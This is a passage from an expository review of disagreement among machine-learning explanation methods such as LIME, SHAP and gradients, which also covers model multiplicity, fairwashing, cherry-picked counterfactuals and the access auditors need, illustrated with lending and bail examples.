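Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare the order of a set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

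Here are two invented explanations of one loan refusal, with a plus for features that favoured approval:

| Position | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Bankruptcy (−) | Bankruptcy (+) |
| 3 | Debts (−) | Age (+) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Debts (−) |
| 5 | Age (+) | Savings (+) |

For the top four features, feature agreement is 0.75, rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0.5, and signed rank agreement is 0.25. Over all five features, the rank correlation is 0.7 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.8. The explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy helped, but someone who saw only the 0.8 would think they were close.

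Rank agreement can also make explanations look further apart than they are. If two lists of eleven features are the same except that one has an extra feature at the top, every shared feature moves down a place and the score is zero. A softer version in the paper's appendix gives partial credit when a feature's ranks in the two lists are close, and would score these lists at 0.83. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with softer measures like this one.

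### Results on tables, text and images

The study compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input. It applied them to models trained on four datasets: a table of seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a table of twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants, a set of news sentences and a set of photographs. The researchers used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random noise should account for little of the disagreement.

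For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked features in partly opposite orders. Two pairs agreed strongly: plain gradients with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients.

These scores should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The researchers looked at the top five of the seven COMPAS features, and two random lists of five from seven have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. A score of 0.7 would therefore be no evidence of agreement, though on a model with hundreds of features it would be far above chance.

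Agreement was much lower on the news sentences. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, which are about a quarter of a typical sentence. Random lists would score about 0.02, so the methods were a little better than chance at putting the same word in the same position. They agreed more on which words to include, at least within the gradient family. Plain gradients and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 for random lists.

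On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed very well, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a rank correlation of 0.90 and even a signed rank agreement of 0.82. For these two methods, the researchers divided each photograph into regions that followed the outlines of objects, whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

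The size of the features probably explains much of this contrast. A photograph has few objects but tens of thousands of pixels, and most pixels matter so little that their ranking is close to arbitrary. But the study changed the methods and the features at the same time, so we can't determine from it how much each contributed. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but agreement ranged from almost perfect to none.

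Disagreement on the tables was similar or stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, a simple linear method. The neural network was also the least accurate of the four models on both tables. Its accuracy was 73% on the COMPAS data, compared with 79% for the best model, and 64% on the German loans, compared with 73% for the best model, so a bank would have had little reason to use it. The researchers also tried tables with more features, up to 128. Disagreement did not change drastically overall, though LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less with the other methods on the table with the most features.

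### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 13 academics and 12 people from industry, about half of whom they had also interviewed. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions about defendants, and was told to assume that the prediction of high risk was correct. According to the paper's main text, the pairs were chosen for strong disagreement. An appendix instead describes them as the cases with the highest rank correlation, but this is probably a mistake, because participants answered 68% of the time that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

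Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one of the explanations to rely on or say that it depended, and they said that it depended 38% of the time. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. The most common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data (23%).

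Preferring the method with the better theory can be sensible if the theory fits the question. Relying on intuition is riskier because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant remarked that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of bias in the data. If the network did rely on age and race, anyone who dismissed that explanation as implausible would miss the warning.

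Of the 19 participants who also described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention. Seven of the 14 used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five didn't know what to do, and two would use a measure such as fidelity.

The paper reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, which is 12 people out of 14. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The two people who would use a faithfulness measure still have to choose one, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that these measures also conflict.

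### Correct explanations that disagree

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models cause more disagreement because each method is more likely to give a false explanation, and false explanations can differ. That may be part of the reason, but correct explanations can disagree too.

Suppose a lender's score multiplies an applicant's weekly hours of work by her hourly pay:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

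Here $x_1$ is hours in tens and $x_2$ is pay in tens of pounds. An applicant who works 20 hours at £10 is at $(2,1)$ and scores 2. The gradient at that point is $(x_2,x_1)=(1,2)$. The Shapley value of her hours, compared with one other person at $(b_1,b_2)$, is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[f(2,b_2)-f(b_1,b_2)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f(2,1)-f(b_1,1)\bigr]$$

which averages the effect of switching to her hours before and after switching to her pay. The result depends on the person she is compared with:

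| Explanation | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley, compared with someone with no hours and no pay, (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley, compared with someone who works 10 unpaid hours, (1,0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley, compared with someone who works 30 unpaid hours, (3,0) | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley, compared with someone on £10 an hour who has no work, (0,1) | 2 | 0 |

Every row is correct. Working less than the volunteer makes no difference to her score at the volunteer's pay of zero but lowers it by one point at her own pay, so her hours get the average, −0.5, in the fourth row. The gradient is positive because working more would raise her score. The two explanations are compatible, since both suggest that she would score higher if she worked more, but most of the people interviewed would have called the opposite signs a disagreement.

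In this example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same numbers when they use the same baseline, so the choice of comparison person matters more than the choice between the two methods.

Even a linear model can have conflicting explanations. Suppose the score is savings plus three times income, and an applicant has average income but savings two units above average. The gradient ranks income first, because a unit of income adds 3 points and a unit of savings adds 1. SHAP gives 0 to income and 2 to savings, because only the applicant's savings differ from the average.

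Methods can also differ in the size of the neighbourhood they use around the case. Krishna and colleagues describe follow-up work by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), who showed that all of these methods fit a linear approximation to the model near the case, but with different neighbourhoods and different ways of measuring error. Suppose a score varies as $x-x^3$, where $x$ is the distance from an applicant's present income. The slope at her income is 1, so a slightly higher income would raise her score. But a straight line fitted to the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has a slope of −2.4, because a much higher income would lower it. A gradient method would give a slope of 1, and LIME with a wide neighbourhood would give something like −2.4.

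This also explains why some pairs of methods agreed on the COMPAS data. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients at points close to the case, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both multiply a slope by the size of the feature. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the method that best approximates the model over the range of inputs the user cares about.

### Whether the methods ought to agree

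Sarpong and Commey use a similar example to argue that methods which compute different quantities have no reason to agree. They recommend four checks before calling a conflict a real disagreement:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output, and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features.
3. Rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error.
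4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the difference remains.

Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured would fail the second check. A gradient and a SHAP value measure different things, so a low correlation between them doesn't show that either is unreliable.

This answers the charge that the methods contradict one another, but it doesn't help people who think they are asking a single question. An applicant who receives a list headed "most important factors" can't tell whether the bank compared her with the average customer or measured the effect of a small change. Data scientists often don't make the distinction either. Most of the reasons that participants in the user study gave were about the method's reputation or how its results looked, though one participant replied that the choice of method depended on whether one wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline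 person or understand how the model behaved near the defendant's case.

### Interactions and correlated features

Some disagreements reveal something about the model. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace them to two causes. One is that features interact and methods divide their joint effect differently. The other is that features are correlated and methods fill in missing values differently, as the "regardless" and "matching" versions of SHAP do.

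Suppose a score contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and $x_1$ averages zero. A method that varies $x_1$ alone and averages over $x_2$ assigns $x_1$ no effect, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that measures what $x_1$ adds when every other feature is known assigns all of $3x_1x_2$ to $x_1$, while SHAP assigns it half.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods of this kind treat missing features the same way, the difference between their results is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. The methods therefore agree if there are no interactions, and a developer who sees them conflict has a reason to look for one. The theorem covers a narrower problem than the one data scientists describe, because the paper's definition of disagreement excludes sampling error and LIME's choice of neighbourhood.

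Their software, GRANITE, looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. In the example, it would separate cases with $x_2=1$ from those with $x_2=-1$. All three methods give the effect of $x_1$ as $3x_1$ within the first group and $-3x_1$ within the second.

Splitting the data into groups reduced the disagreement between explanations of models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the time of day differs between the two. A single split left between 21% and 42% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the explanations compared. Three levels of splits, which produce at most eight groups, left between 2% and 16%.

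Bicycle rentals suit this approach because a day is either a working day or not. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that when effects change gradually, the software may need so many groups that the result is hard to understand.

Reading the explanations without the groups can also mislead. Every case in the working-day group is a working day, so explanations within that group give the feature no credit. If a lender's model treated men and women differently, splitting the applicants by sex could make the explanations agree and remove sex from all of them. An auditor would then have to see how the software had divided the applicants to detect the discrimination.

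### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The disagreements so far have been between explanations of a single model. Explanations can also differ because of model multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models that work differently. Two banks with such models could use the same explanation method, refuse the same applicant and correctly give her different reasons.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured disagreement between explanations on 24 datasets, including data on loans, medical diagnoses and criminal justice. For each dataset, it trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression, using three random seeds. All five models gave the same label to about 68% of the test cases. On those cases, it compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

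The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression, and the latter average fell to 0.29 on datasets with more than 50 features. In 77% of pairs, the explanations differed on at least one of their top three features.

On census data, a tree model and a logistic regression predicted the same income bracket for 200 people, but the models' top three features differed for 199 of them. The tree model relied mostly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on education, sex and age. An auditor who looked for sex among the main reasons would have flagged only the logistic regression.

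When these models made "the same prediction", they gave the same label but not necessarily the same score. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label, but their Shapley values have to differ somewhere because they add up to the difference between the score and the average. If two models gave the same score to every possible input, exact Shapley values calculated in the same way would be identical, however the models worked internally. The study therefore found real differences between models that comparing their labels had hidden. Logistic regression was also a little less accurate, averaging 79% compared with 82–83% for the trees.

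The gap between trees and logistic regression may partly come from the software. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP, an exact method for trees, on the tree models and Kernel SHAP on logistic regression. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP can treat missing features in either of the two standard ways, so a setting that didn't match Kernel SHAP's would lower the agreement. In a smaller test that used LIME for every model, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58, a gap less than a third as large. The smaller gap could also come from LIME's linear approximation, to which Thackshanaramana attributes it.

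A second experiment was meant to rule out chance differences in training by giving the models identical training data. The correlation was 1.000 between tree models with different random seeds, but 0.37 between a tree model and logistic regression. XGBoost, the tree software, makes no random choices with its default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. Comparing different boosted-tree programs is more informative, and gave correlations of only 0.71 to 0.73.

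Explanations sometimes disagreed even between neural networks of the same kind. In a further comparison, the correlation between explanations was below 0.5 for 34% of pairs of neural networks, compared with 10% of pairs of tree models and 7% of pairs of linear models. Thackshanaramana suggests that training can lead to different solutions that give similar predictions, and acknowledges that this complicates the claim that the type of model determines the explanation.

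This finding doesn't make the bank's explanation to a refused applicant wrong, because she is asking only about the bank's own model. It matters more to the bank when it chooses a model, because that choice also determines the reasons its customers will receive. It matters most to anyone who takes the explanation as a fact about borrowers in general, because an equally accurate model might have supported a different explanation.

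Counterfactual explanations can conflict for the same reason. Suppose one model refuses an applicant because her income is below £35,000 and another because her debts are above £5,000. Each model yields a true counterfactual, but acting on one won't change the other model's decision. If the bank replaces the first model with the second while she is looking for a better-paid job, its advice to earn more will no longer help her. Thackshanaramana notes this problem but doesn't measure it. Two counterfactuals from a single model don't conflict in this way, since both can be true at once.

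### Training a model so that its explanations agree

A developer can also change the model to make the explanations agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimise a combination of two penalties:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{errors}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

$L_{\text{errors}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. $L_{\text{disagreement}}$ grows as plain gradients and Integrated Gradients become less correlated, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term.

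On Californian house prices, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME also rose, from 56% to 79%, although the training had used neither. Two random orders would agree on 50% of pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME had initially agreed barely more often than chance.

Increasing the agreement between explanations made the networks somewhat less accurate. On the electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

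Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. They chose the two gradient methods partly because making their explanations match should push the network towards a linear function. If that happened, the explanations agree more because the network has become simpler, which would be an improvement. But a developer who can train a network to produce matching explanations might also train it to produce misleading ones.

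### Agreement as evidence of truth

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest using agreement between explanation methods as a sanity check, and many data scientists seem to run several methods for this reason. Agreement is a weaker check if the methods make the same mistakes.

Suppose that a model has ten features and that LIME and SHAP each name the most important one correctly 60% of the time. When either is wrong, it names one of the other nine at random. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 36% of the time and agree on the same wrong feature only 1.8% of the time. The probability that they are right when they agree is

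$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.018}\approx 0.95$$

But if the methods always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence from one method and the probability stays at 60%.

Real methods are somewhere between these extremes, and some pairs have obvious flaws in common. Like gradient × input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to a black pixel, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. If a network recognises a dark object by its darkness, both methods will make the same error of leaving out that evidence. Their close agreement on the COMPAS data is therefore weak evidence that either is correct.

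Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score that measures agreement between models. It is the average rank correlation between several models' explanations of the same case. When four models scored above 0.7, their explanation agreed with a fifth model's 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they scored below 0.5. A scientist can use the score to see when it would be unsafe to draw conclusions from a single model. A bank can't use it to check whether its explanation is faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation of an unusual model would score badly. The score also can't detect a fault that all the models share. If every network learned to diagnose an infection from the marker on the X-ray, their explanations would agree very well.

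### Approving a model on the strength of one explanation

Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations when they make consequential decisions. This is how disagreement usually becomes an argument against deployment. If a team runs several methods, gets conflicting results and picks one by habit or intuition, its approval of the model rests on a more or less arbitrary choice. The interviewee who had seen conflicting explanations of a bankruptcy came close to describing this, and would trust the prediction only with the explanation in which the bankruptcy counted towards the loan denial, although the prediction was the same in both cases.

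Running a second explanation method can make a review worse if the team believes whichever explanation looks more sensible. Suppose a lending model improperly relies on postcode, and LIME and SHAP each have a 60% chance of revealing this, independently of each other. A team that uses only SHAP will miss the fault 40% of the time. A team that runs both and believes the more sensible-looking explanation will catch the fault only if both reveal it, so it will miss it 64% of the time. If the team instead investigates whenever either explanation looks wrong, it will miss the fault only 16% of the time.

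Nobody has shown that real approvals go wrong in this way. Participants in the user study chose between explanations of a prediction they had to assume was correct, and they never decided whether to approve a model. A bank would normally also have evidence of the model's accuracy. But about a third of the participants' reasons were based on intuition, and the second team's review is worse because the team relies on intuition too.

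The argument is therefore stronger against this way of reviewing models than against the models. A bank can decide what it needs to know before it sees any explanations, and choose a method and baseline to match. If another method then identifies postcode as important, the bank should test the model on altered postcodes instead of asking which explanation is more believable.

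## Demonstrations that explanations can be manipulated

A bank that chooses between conflicting explanations out of habit may mislead itself. When it expects a refused applicant to complain, it also has a motive to deceive her. Critics often discuss such deception together with explanations that are wrong even though nobody tampered with them, but the two problems have different causes and remedies.

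An explanation can be fragile by accident, meaning that a trivial change in an applicant's details produces quite different reasons. Someone can also alter a model to make its explanations look harmless, or the owner can leave the model unchanged and give whichever correct explanation is most convenient. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) concentrates on choosing among correct explanations, because the people who supply explanations may have no authority to change the model.

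Intent is also a matter of degree. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area in which people ignore or exploit limitations they know about. A bank that keeps unreliable explanation software because it likes the results would be in this area.

### Explanations that are fragile by accident

Suppose a lender's score is the larger of two numbers, $a$ based on an applicant's income and $b$ based on her savings:

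$$f(a,b)=\max(a,b)$$

If $a=5.00$ and $b=4.99$, the gradient gives all the weight to income. If a few more pounds in savings raise $b$ to 5.01, the score rises by only 0.01, but the gradient, which is correct in both cases, now gives all the weight to savings.

Many neural networks consist of pieces joined in this way. Sarpong and Commey explain that the slope of such a network is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges, while the output hardly changes. Researchers have used this to find nearly invisible changes to an image that transform the heatmap without changing the prediction.

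Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that common tests of fragility count faults in the network as faults in the explanation. When they added faint random noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and slightly stronger noise raised this to 85%. If the network's classification changes, the explanation should change too. Kiourti and colleagues would therefore compare explanations only for inputs that are close together and get nearly the same score. The lending example would still count as fragile under this rule.

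Developers can try to make explanations harder to manipulate, but a model with robust explanations can still be useless. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) warns that a model may reach its maximum robustness only after its accuracy has collapsed to chance, since a network that ignores its input has the same gradient for every input. The paper therefore also ranks methods on accuracy and training time, and the best method overall was still competitive on robustness.

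Making explanations robust can conflict with giving good advice. Fokkema and colleagues proved that useful advice must sometimes differ sharply between similar people. Robustness also doesn't stop a bank from switching to another explanation method.

### Models altered to look harmless

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that LIME and SHAP could give innocuous explanations for a model that decided by race. This is possible because an explanation summarises only the behaviour that the method examined. LIME and SHAP learn about a model partly from artificial cases, and Bordt and colleagues point out that a model's decisions about real cases place few limits on its decisions about artificial ones.

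They think an examiner who reads the source code could in principle detect some deliberate tampering of this kind. A bank that alters its model also has to involve developers, and it leaves traces in its software. It takes less risk by choosing among true explanations of an unaltered model.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect an explanation: the method, its settings, the exact model, and, for methods such as SHAP, the comparison group. Each choice has several defensible options.

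Researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a standard dataset of German loan applicants. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression, though the models were similarly accurate (76% and 74%).

Goethals and colleagues describe a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, for whom eight search methods each found a counterfactual. One changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another changed only the entry for other investments. The researchers observe that switching methods could bring any of the 14 features into the explanation. Four of those features, including sex, appear only in a counterfactual that changed all 14 at once. Few people would read that counterfactual as a sign of sex discrimination, so an applicant could be shown all eight and still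 not know whether her sex mattered.

A company can also choose a convenient surrogate for its whole model, and *Fairwashing* (2019) warned that it could use this surrogate to rationalise unfair decisions. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that these surrogates can also justify later decisions about people who were not part of the original complaint, and can fit other black-box models. The researchers expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

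An honest surrogate can make a model look fairer by accident. Suppose a black box approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate reproduces 90% of its approvals and 90% of its refusals in each group. The surrogate then approves 58% of men and 42% of women, so a gap of 20 percentage points looks like one of 16. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, derive a formula for the difference when the surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups:

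$$\Delta_B\,(1+F-T)$$

Here $\Delta_B$ is the black box's gap, $T$ is the share of its approvals that the surrogate reproduces, and $F$ is the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. In the example this gives $20\times(1+0.1-0.9)=4$ points. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing as long as the black box is unfair, but their definition counts honest mistakes as fairwashing.

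Comparing how well a surrogate copies the black box in each group can reveal deliberate deception, because a surrogate built to look fair has to make different errors about men and women. In tests on criminal justice, income and bank marketing data, this comparison distinguished deceptive surrogates from honest ones. When companies tried to evade the test, their surrogates still showed a gap of more than 10 points.

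The test requires only the complainants' data, the company's decisions and the surrogate's predictions. But an auditor with this information could compare the company's decisions about men and women directly, without the surrogate. In the example, she would see the full 20-point gap.

### When the supplier and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that the value of an explanation depends on what its supplier wants. A developer looking for a fault in her own model benefits from trying several explanation methods, because any of them might expose it. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. The context is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the applicant may want to challenge the decision and the bank wants it to stand.

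They argue that the applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision or improve her chances only if the explanation is correct. But a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so she can't show that the bank should have given her a different explanation. The bank can pick one that is hard to contest. She could learn over time whether to trust the explanations of a person she dealt with regularly, but the bank may give her only one.

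An outside examiner could check whether the explanation fits the model, but only by running test cases through it. Bordt and colleagues say an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions.

A fictional case in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) supports much of this argument. A lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. As in the example from Martens and colleagues, it doesn't tell her that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. The explanation was true and useful, but it delayed her loan by two years and deprived her of the chance to complain of discrimination.

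The argument is weaker when the applicant only wants advice. A bank gains from turning a refused applicant into a reliable customer, so their interests partly coincide. But Goethals and colleagues suggest that a company could give harder-to-follow advice to people it doesn't want as customers, or steer borrowers towards the interest rate that earns it the most.

An explanation isn't always redundant for the applicant either, since she can't test the model herself. If the bank tells her that debts of £8,000 counted against her but she owes only £800, she can correct the record whatever the bank's motives were. Even an examiner may find honest explanations useful. *XAudit* (2022) found that every type of explanation it tested reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, but it left audits with incorrect explanations, which a dishonest bank could supply, to future research.

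Whether a context is cooperative or adversarial depends more on the question being asked than on the industry. Bordt and colleagues class medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree". A hospital and its patient both want the right diagnosis before an operation, but if the operation goes wrong, the hospital may prefer an explanation that puts the blame elsewhere.

### Detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals

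Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by comparing an explanation with the alternatives. Let $E(x)$ be all the counterfactuals that the provider's models and methods can produce for applicant $x$, and let $u(x,e)$ measure the quality of counterfactual $e$, for example by how few features it changes. Apart from ties, which need a separate rule, $e$ is cherry-picked if a better one exists:

$$\exists\, e'\in E(x):\; u(x,e')>u(x,e)$$

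Alice's lender had said it preferred explanations that change fewer features, but it gave her one that changed two and withheld one that changed only her gender.

An auditor needs to know $E(x)$ and $u$ to apply this definition, and has to rely on the provider to disclose them. The researchers simulated an audit on US census data in which the provider avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the provider's code and stated measure of quality. In one version, the first 10 cases were all consistent with that measure, but 8 of the first 100 were not. If 8% of all cases are inconsistent, an auditor who checks 10 at random will miss the problem 43% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for 50 cases.

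A larger sample doesn't help if the provider chose its stated measure after seeing the results. Rerunning the stated procedure can confirm that it produces the explanation, but can't show what else the provider tried. An auditor with no information about the procedure is even worse off, because almost any explanation could be the best one under some model and some measure of quality.

Quality scores for explanations don't reveal the selection either. Hinns and colleagues compared selective and unrestricted explanations 100 times, averaging each comparison over 500 people. In 25 of the comparisons, the selective explanations changed fewer features and so looked better. Their search method is partly random, and the resulting variation was large enough to hide the selection.

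They therefore recommend restricting the provider's choices in advance. Regulators could set standard methods and quality measures for an industry such as banking, and providers could declare their random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) before generating any explanations. This seems more promising than trying to infer a bank's motives from a counterfactual, but the bank could still choose its model, which also affects the counterfactuals.

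### The access an auditor needs

Refused applicants could try to check a bank's explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people this would take. They treat each explanation as a simple rule that applies to a region around the applicant, as an anchor does, so other applicants in the region provide evidence about whether the rule is right. The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of all applicants in the smallest region.

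In a pool of 10,000 applicants, a rule that covers 1% of applicants would apply to about 100 people, which is enough to see whether it usually holds, but a rule that covers one applicant in a million would probably apply to nobody else in the pool. The region an explanation covers can become this small when there are many features. In one example with $d$ features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 features.

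They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is too sweeping, because they also prove that pooling works when the regions are large, and they accept that rules for simple tabular data may be auditable. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP. But passing the audit would only show that the explanations fit the decisions, so it wouldn't rule out the kind of selection that misled Alice.

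An auditor who can submit test applications doesn't need a large pool, because she can invent applicants inside the region. But the bank may treat her applications differently from real ones. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor already knew the true answers for 20 of the 400, she would have about a 10% chance of noticing the changes.

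One proposal is to make the provider give answers about many more people, while encryption hides which answers the auditor retrieves. A dishonest provider would then have to change many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. Auditors can also compare a provider's answers with information from another source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested this on census data and detected one kind of manipulation 57% of the time and another 80%.

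The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran simulated audits of small classifiers. When the auditor was estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra data and computing power helped more than seeing inside the classifier. In another test, she had to detect whether a developer had replaced the classifier's answer for one person with its answer for someone else. Given one substituted and one honest answer, an auditor who saw only the decisions did no better than chance (50%) at telling them apart. With the raw scores and the classifier's internal activity, she succeeded about 69% of the time on average. Goyal and colleagues tested false answers rather than false explanations, and their classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures for a real bank's model might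 differ.

| What the auditor has | What she can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' decisions and explanations | Whether the explanations fit other applicants' decisions, if each covers enough people | Whether the bank withheld other explanations |
| Answers to her own test applications | Whether a counterfactual works, and whether the model treats groups differently | Whether real applicants get the same answers |
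| The model's internal activity as well | Whether an answer seems to belong to a different application | Whether the bank has also faked the internal activity |
| The code, data and random seeds | Whether the stated procedure produces the explanation | Whether the bank tried other procedures first |

### Evidence from deployed systems

These studies show that explanations can be manipulated, but not that companies do it. The misuse that Goethals and colleagues describe is hypothetical. Hinns and colleagues call cherry-picking "a real and present risk", but their evidence comes from invented examples and simulations. Bordt and colleagues don't document a case of a company manipulating a deployed model's explanations either.

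Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find. The report makes it more believable that a company would choose its explanations with a regulator in mind, although the case involved search results rather than explanations of a model's decisions.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that manipulation is rare. A cherry-picked explanation can be true and look like any other, so someone in Alice's position would probably never detect it. Banks have a motive and the means to manipulate explanations, but that doesn't show that the practice is common either. Some explanations may also suit the bank unintentionally, since many data scientists choose between methods by habit or intuition.

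### Approving a model on its owner's explanations

A bank's own explanations can be poor evidence that its model is fair, and a regulator can see this without knowing how common manipulation is. Suppose that 10% of lending models discriminate, and that a bank free to choose its explanations can find innocuous ones for 98% of discriminatory models and for every fair one. After seeing innocuous explanations, the regulator should lower its estimate of the probability that the model discriminates only from 10% to 9.8%.

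If the regulator instead chooses the method and the comparison group in advance, and this exposes 70% of discriminatory models without flagging fair ones, an innocuous result would lower the probability that the model discriminates to 3.2%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the value of an innocuous explanation depends on who makes these choices. An explanation that counts against the bank is more credible, even when the bank makes the choices, because the bank had a reason to withhold it.

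The bank's explanations may not even show that its model has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. SHAP describes how a model reaches its outputs, not whether they are right, so this isn't a fault in SHAP, but it means that a regulator needs separate evidence of accuracy.

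The regulator should therefore test the decisions itself, by submitting altered applications and comparing approval rates across groups. A bank that wants to protect its trade secrets can allow this without handing over its code. If the bank offers only its own explanations, the regulator should withhold approval, because it has almost no evidence about whether the model discriminates.

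## Experiments on people who rely on explanations

An unfaithful or cherry-picked explanation affects a decision only if someone acts on it. A regulator who knows that a bank chose its own explanations can discount them, but a judge, a doctor or a loan applicant may not think to do so. Researchers have therefore run experiments on how people use explanations, including explanations designed to mislead them.

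### Approving a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that people would reject if they understood it, then tested whether explanations could persuade them to approve it. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. The researchers' model used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

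They wrote the model as a set of readable rules so they could show it to one group of students. Three other groups saw explanations that matched its predictions 97–99% of the time. Each of the 41 students in this stage said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two facts they wanted | 10% |
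| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with the two facts they wanted, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two people. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 9% and 88%.

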